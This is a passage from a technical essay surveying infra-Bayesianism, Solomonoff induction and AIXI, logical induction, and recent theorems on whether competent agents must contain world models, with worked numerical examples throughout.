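Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, partly to prevent such reversals. It keeps the maximin rule but changes what is in the set. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present the finite case, each member is a probability function μ with a scale factor λ and an added constant b. It gives an act with return f the value

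λ × E(f) + b,

where E(f) is the expected return under μ. The value of the act for the agent is the lowest that any member gives it.

When the agent learns that some possibilities are false, it removes them from each member and adds the return it expected from them to that member's constant. In the urn, a member with k black balls keeps 30/90 for red and k/90 for black, and its constant becomes (60 − k)/90, the amount the agent expected to win from yellow. Betting on black is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, or 2/3, for every k. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. A final step rescales all the members together, which doesn't affect the comparison.

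The constant works because the members that make black a poor bet are the ones with many yellow balls, under which the agent was likely to win anyway. Ordinary conditionalization discards that information, but keeping it makes the agent's choice depend on what it would have won if a yellow ball had been drawn. If yellow had paid nothing, the constants would be zero and the agent would bet on red. Sally, who cares only about the money she can still win, would see no reason to treat the two cases differently.

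Kosoy and Appel also wanted agents that could learn without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses they consider. Bayesian guarantees of good performance usually depend on this assumption, which is hard to satisfy in a world that contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of environments that share some feature, such as a slot machine paying out between 30% and 70% of the time, with everything else about the machine left open. The hope is that if the real environment has the feature, the agent can learn to do about as well as that feature guarantees, even without a complete description of the environment.

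### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it mainly on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. They measured regret, the expected reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world. As a check, they ran the agent with only one member in its set, and its results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

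In a bandit with unknown and changing payout rates, the first arm paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, because its worst case was better. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per pull than the better arm, while always choosing the first arm can earn 0.5 less. However, the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of rates. A Bayesian with an even prior over the allowed rates would also choose the second arm, as the paper acknowledges. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn here either, and would keep pulling the second arm however well the first one paid.

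In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agents had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to this and prepared for the worse case, though it used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more. The results below are for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most.

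| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. The badly informed Bayesian had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the other two agents. Thompson sampling, which adds some randomness to an agent's choices, barely helped the badly informed Bayesian, leaving it with a median regret of 595.2. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its regret about 100 times the Bayesian's.

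The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical safe world. A Bayesian that knew which arm paid more would avoid that arm whenever its probability of a risky world was above 0.04, because the expected loss from the trap would then outweigh the extra payouts. A Bayesian that started with a probability of 0.5 would therefore have behaved almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent, with the same benefits and drawbacks. The experiment shows that maximin protects against being wrongly confident of safety, but many ordinary priors would have done so too.

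Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent won't take a second box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and took both boxes when the accuracy was lower, which is optimal. But the agent started with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

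The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment. Its regret grows in proportion to time instead of levelling off. None of the comparisons included an agent that applies maximin to an ordinary credal set, so they don't show how much of the infra-Bayesian agent's performance came from the added constant.

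## Can a finite machine be Bayesian?

The infra-Bayesian agent in those experiments could handle only a few hypotheses. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published a design at the other extreme, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Cox's theorem leaves open where a general reasoner's prior should come from, and Solomonoff's design offers an answer. No computer can run the design exactly, so people disagree about what someone building a working machine can learn from it.

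### Every program as a hypothesis

A reasoner using Solomonoff induction can predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses are all the programs for some universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L). If "print 01 forever" takes 12 bits and "print 01 twenty times, then only 0s" takes 22, the shorter program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The weights add up to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another. The reasoner drops every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts the digit whose remaining programs have the greater total weight.

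Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence. The total weight of the surviving programs starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−1,000), because that program always survives. Each time the reasoner predicts the wrong digit, at least half of the surviving weight disappears. The reasoner therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

Solomonoff proved a similar bound for environments that involve chance. If a program of L bits can compute the true probability of each next digit, the expected sum of the squared differences between the reasoner's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35 × L. Since this sum is finite even for an endless sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero.

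Both bounds require the environment to be computable, which is a very weak form of realizability. A medical program needs the patient's disease to be on its list, whereas Solomonoff's reasoner only needs some program, of any length, to describe its world. But the bound is weak early on, because if the shortest such program has a million bits, the reasoner could in principle get its first million predictions wrong.

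Marcus Hutter extended the design to action in 2000 and called the result AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that contradict its history, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually discounting distant ones. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a complete theory, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open.

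Neither design can run on a real computer. To find the total weight of the programs that print a 1 as the next digit, a computer would have to determine which of infinitely many programs those are. Some programs run for a very long time before printing the digit and others never print anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. A computer can keep running more programs for longer, adding each one's weight when its output matches. Its estimate will rise towards the right value, but the computer can't determine how far below that value the estimate still is.

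Even someone who could run AIXI might not want to. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should ride in an AIXI-controlled self-driving car, because AIXI starts with no knowledge about the Earth, unlike Google's car, which starts with a good deal.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but this has a limited effect on prediction. If a 200-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, switching machines adds at most 200 bits to the length of any program, and so at most 200 to the bound on errors.

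Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI is not guaranteed to recover from a bad prior. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so the data corrects its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal its mistakes.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI obey almost any computable policy. For example, the policy might be never to leave a room. The prior favors the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the agent obeys, but that the agent will get zero reward forever once it disobeys. If this hypothesis gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary universal prior, and rewards range from 0 to 1, disobeying has an expected value below 0.01. The agent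 therefore stays in the room unless it expects less than about 0.01 from obeying. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because an obedient agent would observe the same things if the threat were real. This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as universal as any other.

Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent among all courses of action if it runs for m steps. The universal machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's first m actions, so every course of action has the same expected results when averaged over all the keys.

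Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is Wald's notion of being undominated, with environments in place of states. Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that repeats the same action forever, so this property gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

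One way to ban unnatural machines, such as the indifference machine, which has no programs of m bits or fewer, is to require short translators to and from a reference machine. Leike (2016) considers this in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and notes that someone then has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration would reduce the harm, though this adds something to the Bayesian rule for choosing actions. Program length therefore nearly settles the choice of prior for a predictor with unlimited time, but not for an agent.

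### The missing probability

Solomonoff's probabilities for the next digit don't add up to one, because some programs match the data so far and then print nothing more, and no algorithm can exclude all of them. Suppose that, of the total weight of the programs that match the data, half belongs to programs that print 0 next, 0.3 to programs that print 1, and 0.2 to programs that print nothing more. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to 0.8.

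For AIXI, researchers usually interpret the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, since the silent programs make no prediction. On that reading, the 0.2 can be divided between the two digits in any proportion, which gives a credal set in which 0 has a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 0.7.

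To find an expected value without a full set of probabilities, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. If a utility u is never negative, this is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the lower probability that the utility is at least b. Suppose that a 0 is worth 10 to the agent and a 1 is worth 4. The agent is sure to get at least 4, which contributes 4 to the integral. The lower probability that it gets the other 6 is 0.5, which contributes 3, for a total of 7. This is also the lowest expected value in the credal set, which occurs when all of the missing 0.2 goes to the digit 1. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral is therefore following maximin. If the 0.2 were a chance of death with a value of zero, the expected value would be 6.2. If the agent ignored the silent programs and scaled up the rest, as Solomonoff proposed, it would be 7.75.

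Wyeth and Hutter prove that their method gives AIXI's standard values when the lowest possible reward is zero. The worst outcome after a program stops producing output is then zero reward at every later step, which has the same value as death. In this case, one can describe ordinary AIXI as a maximin agent with a credal set.

The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a machine can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can also approximate from below the best value an agent can achieve in an environment that can itself be approximated from below. On the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. But the advantage does not directly make AIXI easier to approximate. Earlier work had already found versions of AIXI that are as close to optimal as one likes and whose choices a machine can compute in the limit. This means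 the machine's answers eventually stop changing, but nothing indicates when.

The Choquet integral can't reproduce every way of valuing death. If all rewards are negative, death is better than any continuation, so AIXI would seek it. No worst-case calculation over continuations can reproduce that preference. Reading silence as death and reading it as ignorance also lead to different choices when every reward is positive. In an example from the paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. Rewards count for half of their value at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If silence means ignorance, the agent can count on a reward of at least 1 at every step from then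 on. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

As Wyeth and Hutter admit, ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and a well-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. The imprecision here comes from the limits of computation, whereas defenders of credal sets usually attribute imprecision to poor evidence. A reasoner that could tell which programs stop producing output could remove them and be left with ordinary probabilities.

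### How hard it is to apply Bayes' rule

An engineer might abandon the set of all programs and build a belief network with a few hundred propositions. If each proposition has few direct influences, the network avoids the huge number of parameters Davis counted. But computing with the probabilities is harder than storing them. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems in logic, scheduling and routing that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

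Cooper's result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has 100 propositions, each with probability 1/2, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network has nodes for the propositions, nodes for the conditions, and a final node F that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The probability of F is the fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of truth values that solve the puzzle. Anyone who can compute this probability can tell whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

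A program can approximate the probability of F by simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often F is true. The result will nearly always be within about 0.01 of the exact probability. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard too, even with an allowed error of almost 1/2.

To see why, suppose a program could always estimate the probability of A given F with an error below 1/2. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the true probability must be above zero, so some solution makes A true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability must be below 1, so some solution makes A false. The program can set A to that value and then estimate the probability of B in the same way. If the puzzle has a solution, 100 such steps will find one. Simulation doesn't help, because if only one combination in 2¹⁰⁰ makes F true, the program will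 almost certainly never sample it.

These are worst cases. Pearl's message-passing method is fast and exact on the simple networks he designed it for, and many practical networks are not much more complicated. The difficulty also extends beyond Bayesian methods. Replacing the probabilities with intervals can't remove it, because a network with exact probabilities is a special case of one with intervals. Any other theory that let a machine answer the same questions would also have to solve the puzzle. The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby count against the idea that a machine could always have the right posterior, but they give no reason to prefer a rival theory.

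### When every hypothesis is wrong

A machine that considers only some hypotheses may not include the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the machine believes that it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75% and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. After 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails would be an ordinary result, but it would make the machine favour the 75% hypothesis by about 59,000 to 1. With endless tosses, the machine will almost surely keep swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

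A statistician would notice that neither hypothesis predicts anything like 55 heads in 100 tosses and would look for a third. Conditionalization can't prompt this search, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. The machine also needs a separate check of whether any of them fits, and a way to think of new ones.

Solomonoff's reasoner largely avoids the problem by listing every computable hypothesis. But the reasoner is not computable, so a world that contains another reasoner like it may not be on its list. The problem is worse for a finite machine, which is unlikely to have room for an exact description of a world that contains it. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to address this limitation.

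### Uncertainty about logic

More evidence can correct a poor model, but some uncertainty remains however much a machine observes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will output. They may not have seen the coin toss that determined the input, or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they haven't had time to calculate. Looking at the coin would settle the first uncertainty, but only more thinking, or help from someone who has done the calculation, would settle the second.

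Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about a digit of π. If the digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible world, so "the digit is a 7" is true in exactly the same worlds as "1 + 1 = 2". The axioms therefore require both to have probability 1. A reasoner that satisfies them must be logically omniscient, which means it already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement, because anyone who has calculated the digit can sell an uncertain reasoner a bet that is certain to lose.

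The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. One response is to enforce the laws of probability only for relationships that the machine has already proved. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this gives no guidance on what credences the machine should have before it finds a proof, when guidance is most needed.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea that beliefs are betting prices, but limit the computing power of anyone who tries to exploit those prices. A slow theorem-prover supplies their reasoner with theorems. On day n, for example, the reasoner might have every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

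Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence works like the $1 tickets in the Dutch book argument, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its stated price.

The traders are computer programs that use the day and the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell. The time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" could have no stable price. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up. If their orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

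A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem-prover has proved the sentence, every share is worth $1. The trader's gains then grow by 50 cents a day without limit, and it risked only what it spent before the proof appeared.

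A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem-prover later proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if it never proves which one.

The logical induction criterion is that no trader within the time limit can exploit the reasoner. A reasoner that meets it is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one. The program lists all the traders, gives them budgets, and combines them into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Because the large trader's orders change gradually as prices change, there is a set of prices at which it has nothing to gain. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the large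 trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain never exceeds $1, so neither it nor any trader it contains can exploit the reasoner.

Several properties follow from this one criterion:

- In the limit, the prices obey the axioms of probability. Every theorem gets a probability of 1, and every sentence that contradicts the theory gets 0.
- The reasoner can learn patterns long before it has proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes ever longer to run. The price of "on input n, it outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 by day n, even if running the program would take far longer. If the price kept falling short, a trader could keep buying such shares and wait for the proofs.
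- The prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" come to add up to about $1, even while the reasoner can't tell which is true.
- If traders can't predict some very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents.

A logical inductor also assigns a probability to every sentence containing "all" or "some", which McCarthy and Hayes did not know how to do. But if the theory can neither prove nor refute a claim about all numbers, the claim's probability stays below 1 in the limit, however many cases the reasoner confirms. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can always become certain of such claims as confirmed cases accumulate.

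A logical inductor doesn't calculate tomorrow's prices by conditionalizing today's on the new theorems. Its prices can change because it has thought for longer, even if it has learned nothing about the outside world. It can also move a credence away from 0 or 1, which conditionalization never allows. If somebody set all its prices to zero on day 23 alone, the full sequence of prices would still meet the logical induction criterion.

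Early on, a logical inductor's conditional probabilities can exceed 100%. If the price of "A and B" is 12 cents and the price of B is 1 cent, the usual formula gives A a probability of 1,200% given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100%. Yet some Bayesian features return in the long run. If a new axiom is consistent with the old theory, conditioning all the prices on it produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The price of a sentence also comes to match the price the inductor expects it to have later, so the inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction.

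These results are important in theory because they show that there can be a clear standard for a computable reasoner's beliefs even when those beliefs break the axioms of probability at every finite time. They do not bear on the choice between precise and imprecise credences, since the reasoner has to buy and sell at the same price. They are also of little practical use so far, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The criterion constrains prices only in the long run, as the example of day 23 shows, and nobody can say how long a particular pattern will take to learn. The algorithm is also not designed to use its time efficiently or to choose which questions to work on.

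### Is the ideal reasoner a better thinker?

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo objects to the view that good reasoning approximates Solomonoff's ideal, even if its defenders accept all these limits. He argues that the ideal reasoner doesn't think at all, and compares it to Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block that looks up its responses in a gigantic table. In Ngo's version, the table contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. Blockhead would act like a superintelligence for all that time, but studying it would tell us very little about how to build one, because it does no reasoning.

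Solomonoff's reasoner computes how every possible universe would develop up to the latest piece of evidence. It starts with every idea, so it never has to decide which ones are worth considering or come up with a new one. A finite thinker spends much of its effort on these tasks.

Ngo also invents a conversation between Bob, a Bayesian, and Alice, who takes his advice literally. She proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already taken it into account, to consider every far-fetched hypothesis she can think of, and to calculate her credences to as many digits as possible. Bob tells her not to do any of this. His advice is sensible, but it comes from his knowledge of what works for people, not from the Bayesian ideal. Ngo suspects that similar objections apply to logical inductors, though he is less confident.

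One reader replied by comparing Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. Writing its equations on the casing of a car engine won't make the car go any further, but a good engine designer should know them. The reader likewise expected a good AI designer to know about Solomonoff induction, and a good design to approach it, or something like it, as computing power grows without limit.

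Another reader described using a Bayesian ideal to find a fault in a large company's spelling and grammar checker. Part of the program was in effect multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence, although nobody at the company still knew this. It raised two of the quantities to different powers, which made no Bayesian sense and had only appeared to work because the test data overlapped with the training data. Removing the overlap and making the powers equal improved the checker considerably. This is only one person's account, but it shows how the theory can help an engineer spot a mistake in a program that nobody designed as Bayesian. However, the engineer needed only ordinary Bayes' rule and did not have to consider all possible programs.

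The comparison with the Carnot engine works best for small problems like this. An engine that runs between 500 and 300 kelvin can't be more than 40% efficient, so the designer of one that reaches 30% knows how much it could still improve. The designer of the pump monitor can likewise calculate that, with a known fault rate, the best possible rule costs 3.6 per pump. There is no such figure for a general reasoner. Solomonoff's bound depends on the choice of universal machine and on the shortest program that describes the world, which no algorithm can find in general.

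A Carnot engine also reaches its maximum efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. Engineers who need power must aim for a different optimum that takes time into account. Neither Solomonoff induction nor logical induction provides such an optimum for a machine that has to reach a conclusion by a deadline.

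## Does success at prediction and action produce Bayesian structure anyway?

Nobody can build Solomonoff's reasoner, but a machine that predicts and acts well might end up resembling a Bayesian whether or not its designers intended it. Yudkowsky defends a claim of this kind in his essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (on the website Read the Sequences). He argues that if a mind starts out knowing nothing about some part of the world and later has true beliefs about it, some process in that mind must have been "at least vaguely Bayesian".

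### Information has to come from somewhere

Yudkowsky's argument relies on mutual information, which measures how far learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of values and the result is in bits. It is zero when X and Y are independent. If exactly one of 1,024 pumps is faulty and each is equally likely to be the one, finding out which gives 10 bits, the most that ten yes-or-no questions can supply. The pump monitor's warning light provides far less. With one pump in ten faulty, it gives about 0.10 of the 0.47 bits needed to settle whether a pump has a fault.

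If a mind has no mutual information with something at first and 10 bits later on, it must have encountered some evidence in between. Gaining the information without evidence would violate the second law of thermodynamics, because someone who knew the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules could use that knowledge to turn heat into work. Yudkowsky adds that the mind must have processed some of that evidence in the direction Bayes' rule gives, at least some of the time. He accepts that the Bayesian part may be hard to see, and that calling a process Bayesian explains little until someone works out how it is Bayesian.

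A mind clearly needs evidence, but gaining information does not guarantee that it uses the evidence in the right direction. For example, one switch might stop a pump when a warning light is on, while a miswired one stops it when the light is off. Each switch's position carries the same 0.10 bits of information about whether the pump is faulty, because mutual information does not depend on which position means what. Yet the miswired switch does worse whether or not the pump is faulty.

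Yudkowsky could reply that he is talking about true beliefs, and that the miswired switch has false ones, if it has any. He would then be requiring a certain result, namely that the mind's state matches the world more often than it would by chance. The correct switch meets this requirement without representing a probability. MYCIN's certainty factors also meet it, as does a credal set that narrows as evidence comes in. If all of these count as vaguely Bayesian, the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

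Some readers of the essay objected that natural selection can give an animal true beliefs that it never inferred. Another reader answered that selection is a form of updating, with gene frequencies as the probabilities and fitness as the likelihood. The arithmetic supports this, because it is the same as for the pump and its warning light. Suppose one animal in ten inherits a fear of snakes, and 80% of the fearful animals survive to breed, compared with 20% of the others. If all survivors have the same number of young, the share of fearful animals in the next generation is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31.

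The 0.31 is a share of a population, though, and no animal in it has a credence of 0.31. Selection also favours animals that leave more descendants, whether or not their beliefs are accurate. If running away takes little energy and staying could be fatal, selection can favour animals that flee from every rustle in the grass. Their behaviour then carries no information about which rustles are dangerous. So there is an updating process, as the reply claims, but it happens in the animal's ancestry instead of its mind. The same could be true of a neural network, whose training might resemble Bayesian updating even if the finished network never updates anything.

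An agent can also succeed with very little information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. The agent always sees which state it is in and follows a policy that assigns one action to every state. An observer who knows nothing about how the environment works then learns that this policy earns the most reward. They prove that the observer gains exactly n × log₂ m bits about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

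With 20 states and 5 actions, the agent's policy reveals about 46 bits of information about the environment. Describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so this is a tiny part of what there is to know. Specifying which of the 5²⁰ possible policies the agent follows also takes about 46 bits, so the policy need not contain anything beyond its list of actions. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

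### Reading a causal model off good decisions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent does well across many changes to its environment, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct a causal model, meaning a belief network whose arrows run from causes to effects. A causal model gives the probabilities of events and how those probabilities would change if somebody intervened.

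Suppose, in the pump example, that an observer doesn't know how common faults are but can watch a monitor that makes the best decisions. There is no warning light, and the costs are still 10 for stopping a pump and 50 for running a faulty one, so the monitor should stop the pump when the probability of a fault is above 0.2. The observer tells the monitor that a saboteur will break the pump with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, then gradually raises q. If pumps develop faults on their own 10% of the time, the total probability of a fault is q + (1 − q) × 0.1, which reaches 0.2 when q is 1/9. An observer who sees the monitor switch from running to stopping at that point can calculate the 10% fault rate, although the monitor never reported a probability.

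An imperfect monitor gives a less exact estimate. If its choices can lose up to 1 more than the best choice, it could switch anywhere from q = 0.089 to q = 0.133, which would put the observer's estimate between about 0.08 and 0.12. Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to every variable that affects the outcome, including those the agent cannot see. They show that when the agent's regret is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it, although weak causal links may be missing.

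The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under a very wide range of interventions on every relevant variable, when it knows which intervention has taken place. The observer must know what the agent is trying to achieve. At least one change to the environment must alter the best decision, and the agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its success. That last condition excludes most control problems, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop it. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

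### Reading a predictive model off good plans

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that receives new goals in an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the workshop and then restarting the pump, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. They call δ the failure rate.

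Let p be the probability that restarting a jammed pump works. To estimate it, an observer sets a goal with two alternatives. The agent can press a red button and then have at most k of its next 20 restarts work, or it can press a green button and then have more than k of them work. If p is 0.3, the probability of at most 5 successes is 0.42 and the probability of at most 6 is 0.61. A perfect agent therefore presses green for every k up to 5 and red from 6 onwards. The observer sees the change at 6 and estimates p as 6/20. In general, the theorem guarantees that

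error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if p is 0.3. If p is 0.001, the error is at most 0.005, which is nearly five times p. An agent can therefore meet the conditions while knowing very little about rare events.

The result depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goals on the next step, even perfect behaviour puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. In their experiments, however, the method worked even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The observer could still recover the transition probabilities fairly well, and the average error fell as the agents learned to complete longer sequences.

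The probabilities in Savage's theorem fit an agent's preferences but may be wildly wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues instead measure the agent's success in the actual environment, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. Their result also improves on the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. That theorem only shows that a good controller's actions are a definite function of the system's state, and the function can be constant, as with a switch that stops every pump.

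But a model that an observer can recover may not be a belief state. The observer in these examples does all the calculating, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish how the agent uses a model or what it knows. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up all its responses, could meet their conditions if its table covered enough goals. An observer could then extract transition probabilities from its answers, even though the machine had never computed any.

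The recovered probabilities also describe chance events in the environment. A Bayesian has credences about which environment it is in and revises them as evidence arrives, but these theorems would apply equally to an agent that had permanently stopped learning. The theorems support the view that general competence requires a great deal of information about how the world works, but not the view that it requires a prior or updating by conditionalization.

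### When the agent can't see everything

A Bayesian belief state is most useful when part of the world is hidden, but the 2025 theorem covers only agents that can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below 1/2, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the red and green buttons every time, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

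Cifuentes points out that the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states. In that case, after the first button, moving at random is as good as anything else, and the agent may reach its goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden transition probabilities.

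Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to a belief state by asking what an agent has to remember. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and is scored by its average regret over many such bets. Suppose a pump has a 0.8 probability of failing within the hour if its warning light flashed earlier, and a 0.2 probability if it didn't. The light is now off in both cases. A monitor that doesn't remember the flash has to bet the same way in both, so whichever way it bets, it is right half the time on average. That is 37.5% below the best possible success rate of 80%. A monitor with a small enough average regret must therefore remember the flash.

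This is good evidence for the causal claim that the need to perform well affects what goes on inside a system. However, the monitor only needs to remember one yes-or-no fact, which a latch could do. Nayebi notes that a Bayesian belief state is only one way of keeping the necessary distinctions. Bets at even odds don't reveal probabilities either, since a monitor should bet on failure whether the probability of failure is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that even an observer who can question a perfect agent cannot generally recover its probabilities from such bets.

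An observer can learn more by offering the agent a choice between a bet on failure and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the observer uses ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances and the agent always chooses correctly, the observer's average squared error is at most 1/400, equivalent to a typical error of 0.05. To choose well every time, the agent has to behave roughly as if it had a single probability for the failure.

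The theorem assumes that the agent already performs well, which an agent can't reliably do until it has had some way to learn the relevant probabilities. Someone who has never seen a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn has no way to ensure low regret on bets about black, whatever theory they follow. The theorem therefore doesn't count against credal sets in the cases where people most want to use them, because it doesn't apply there.

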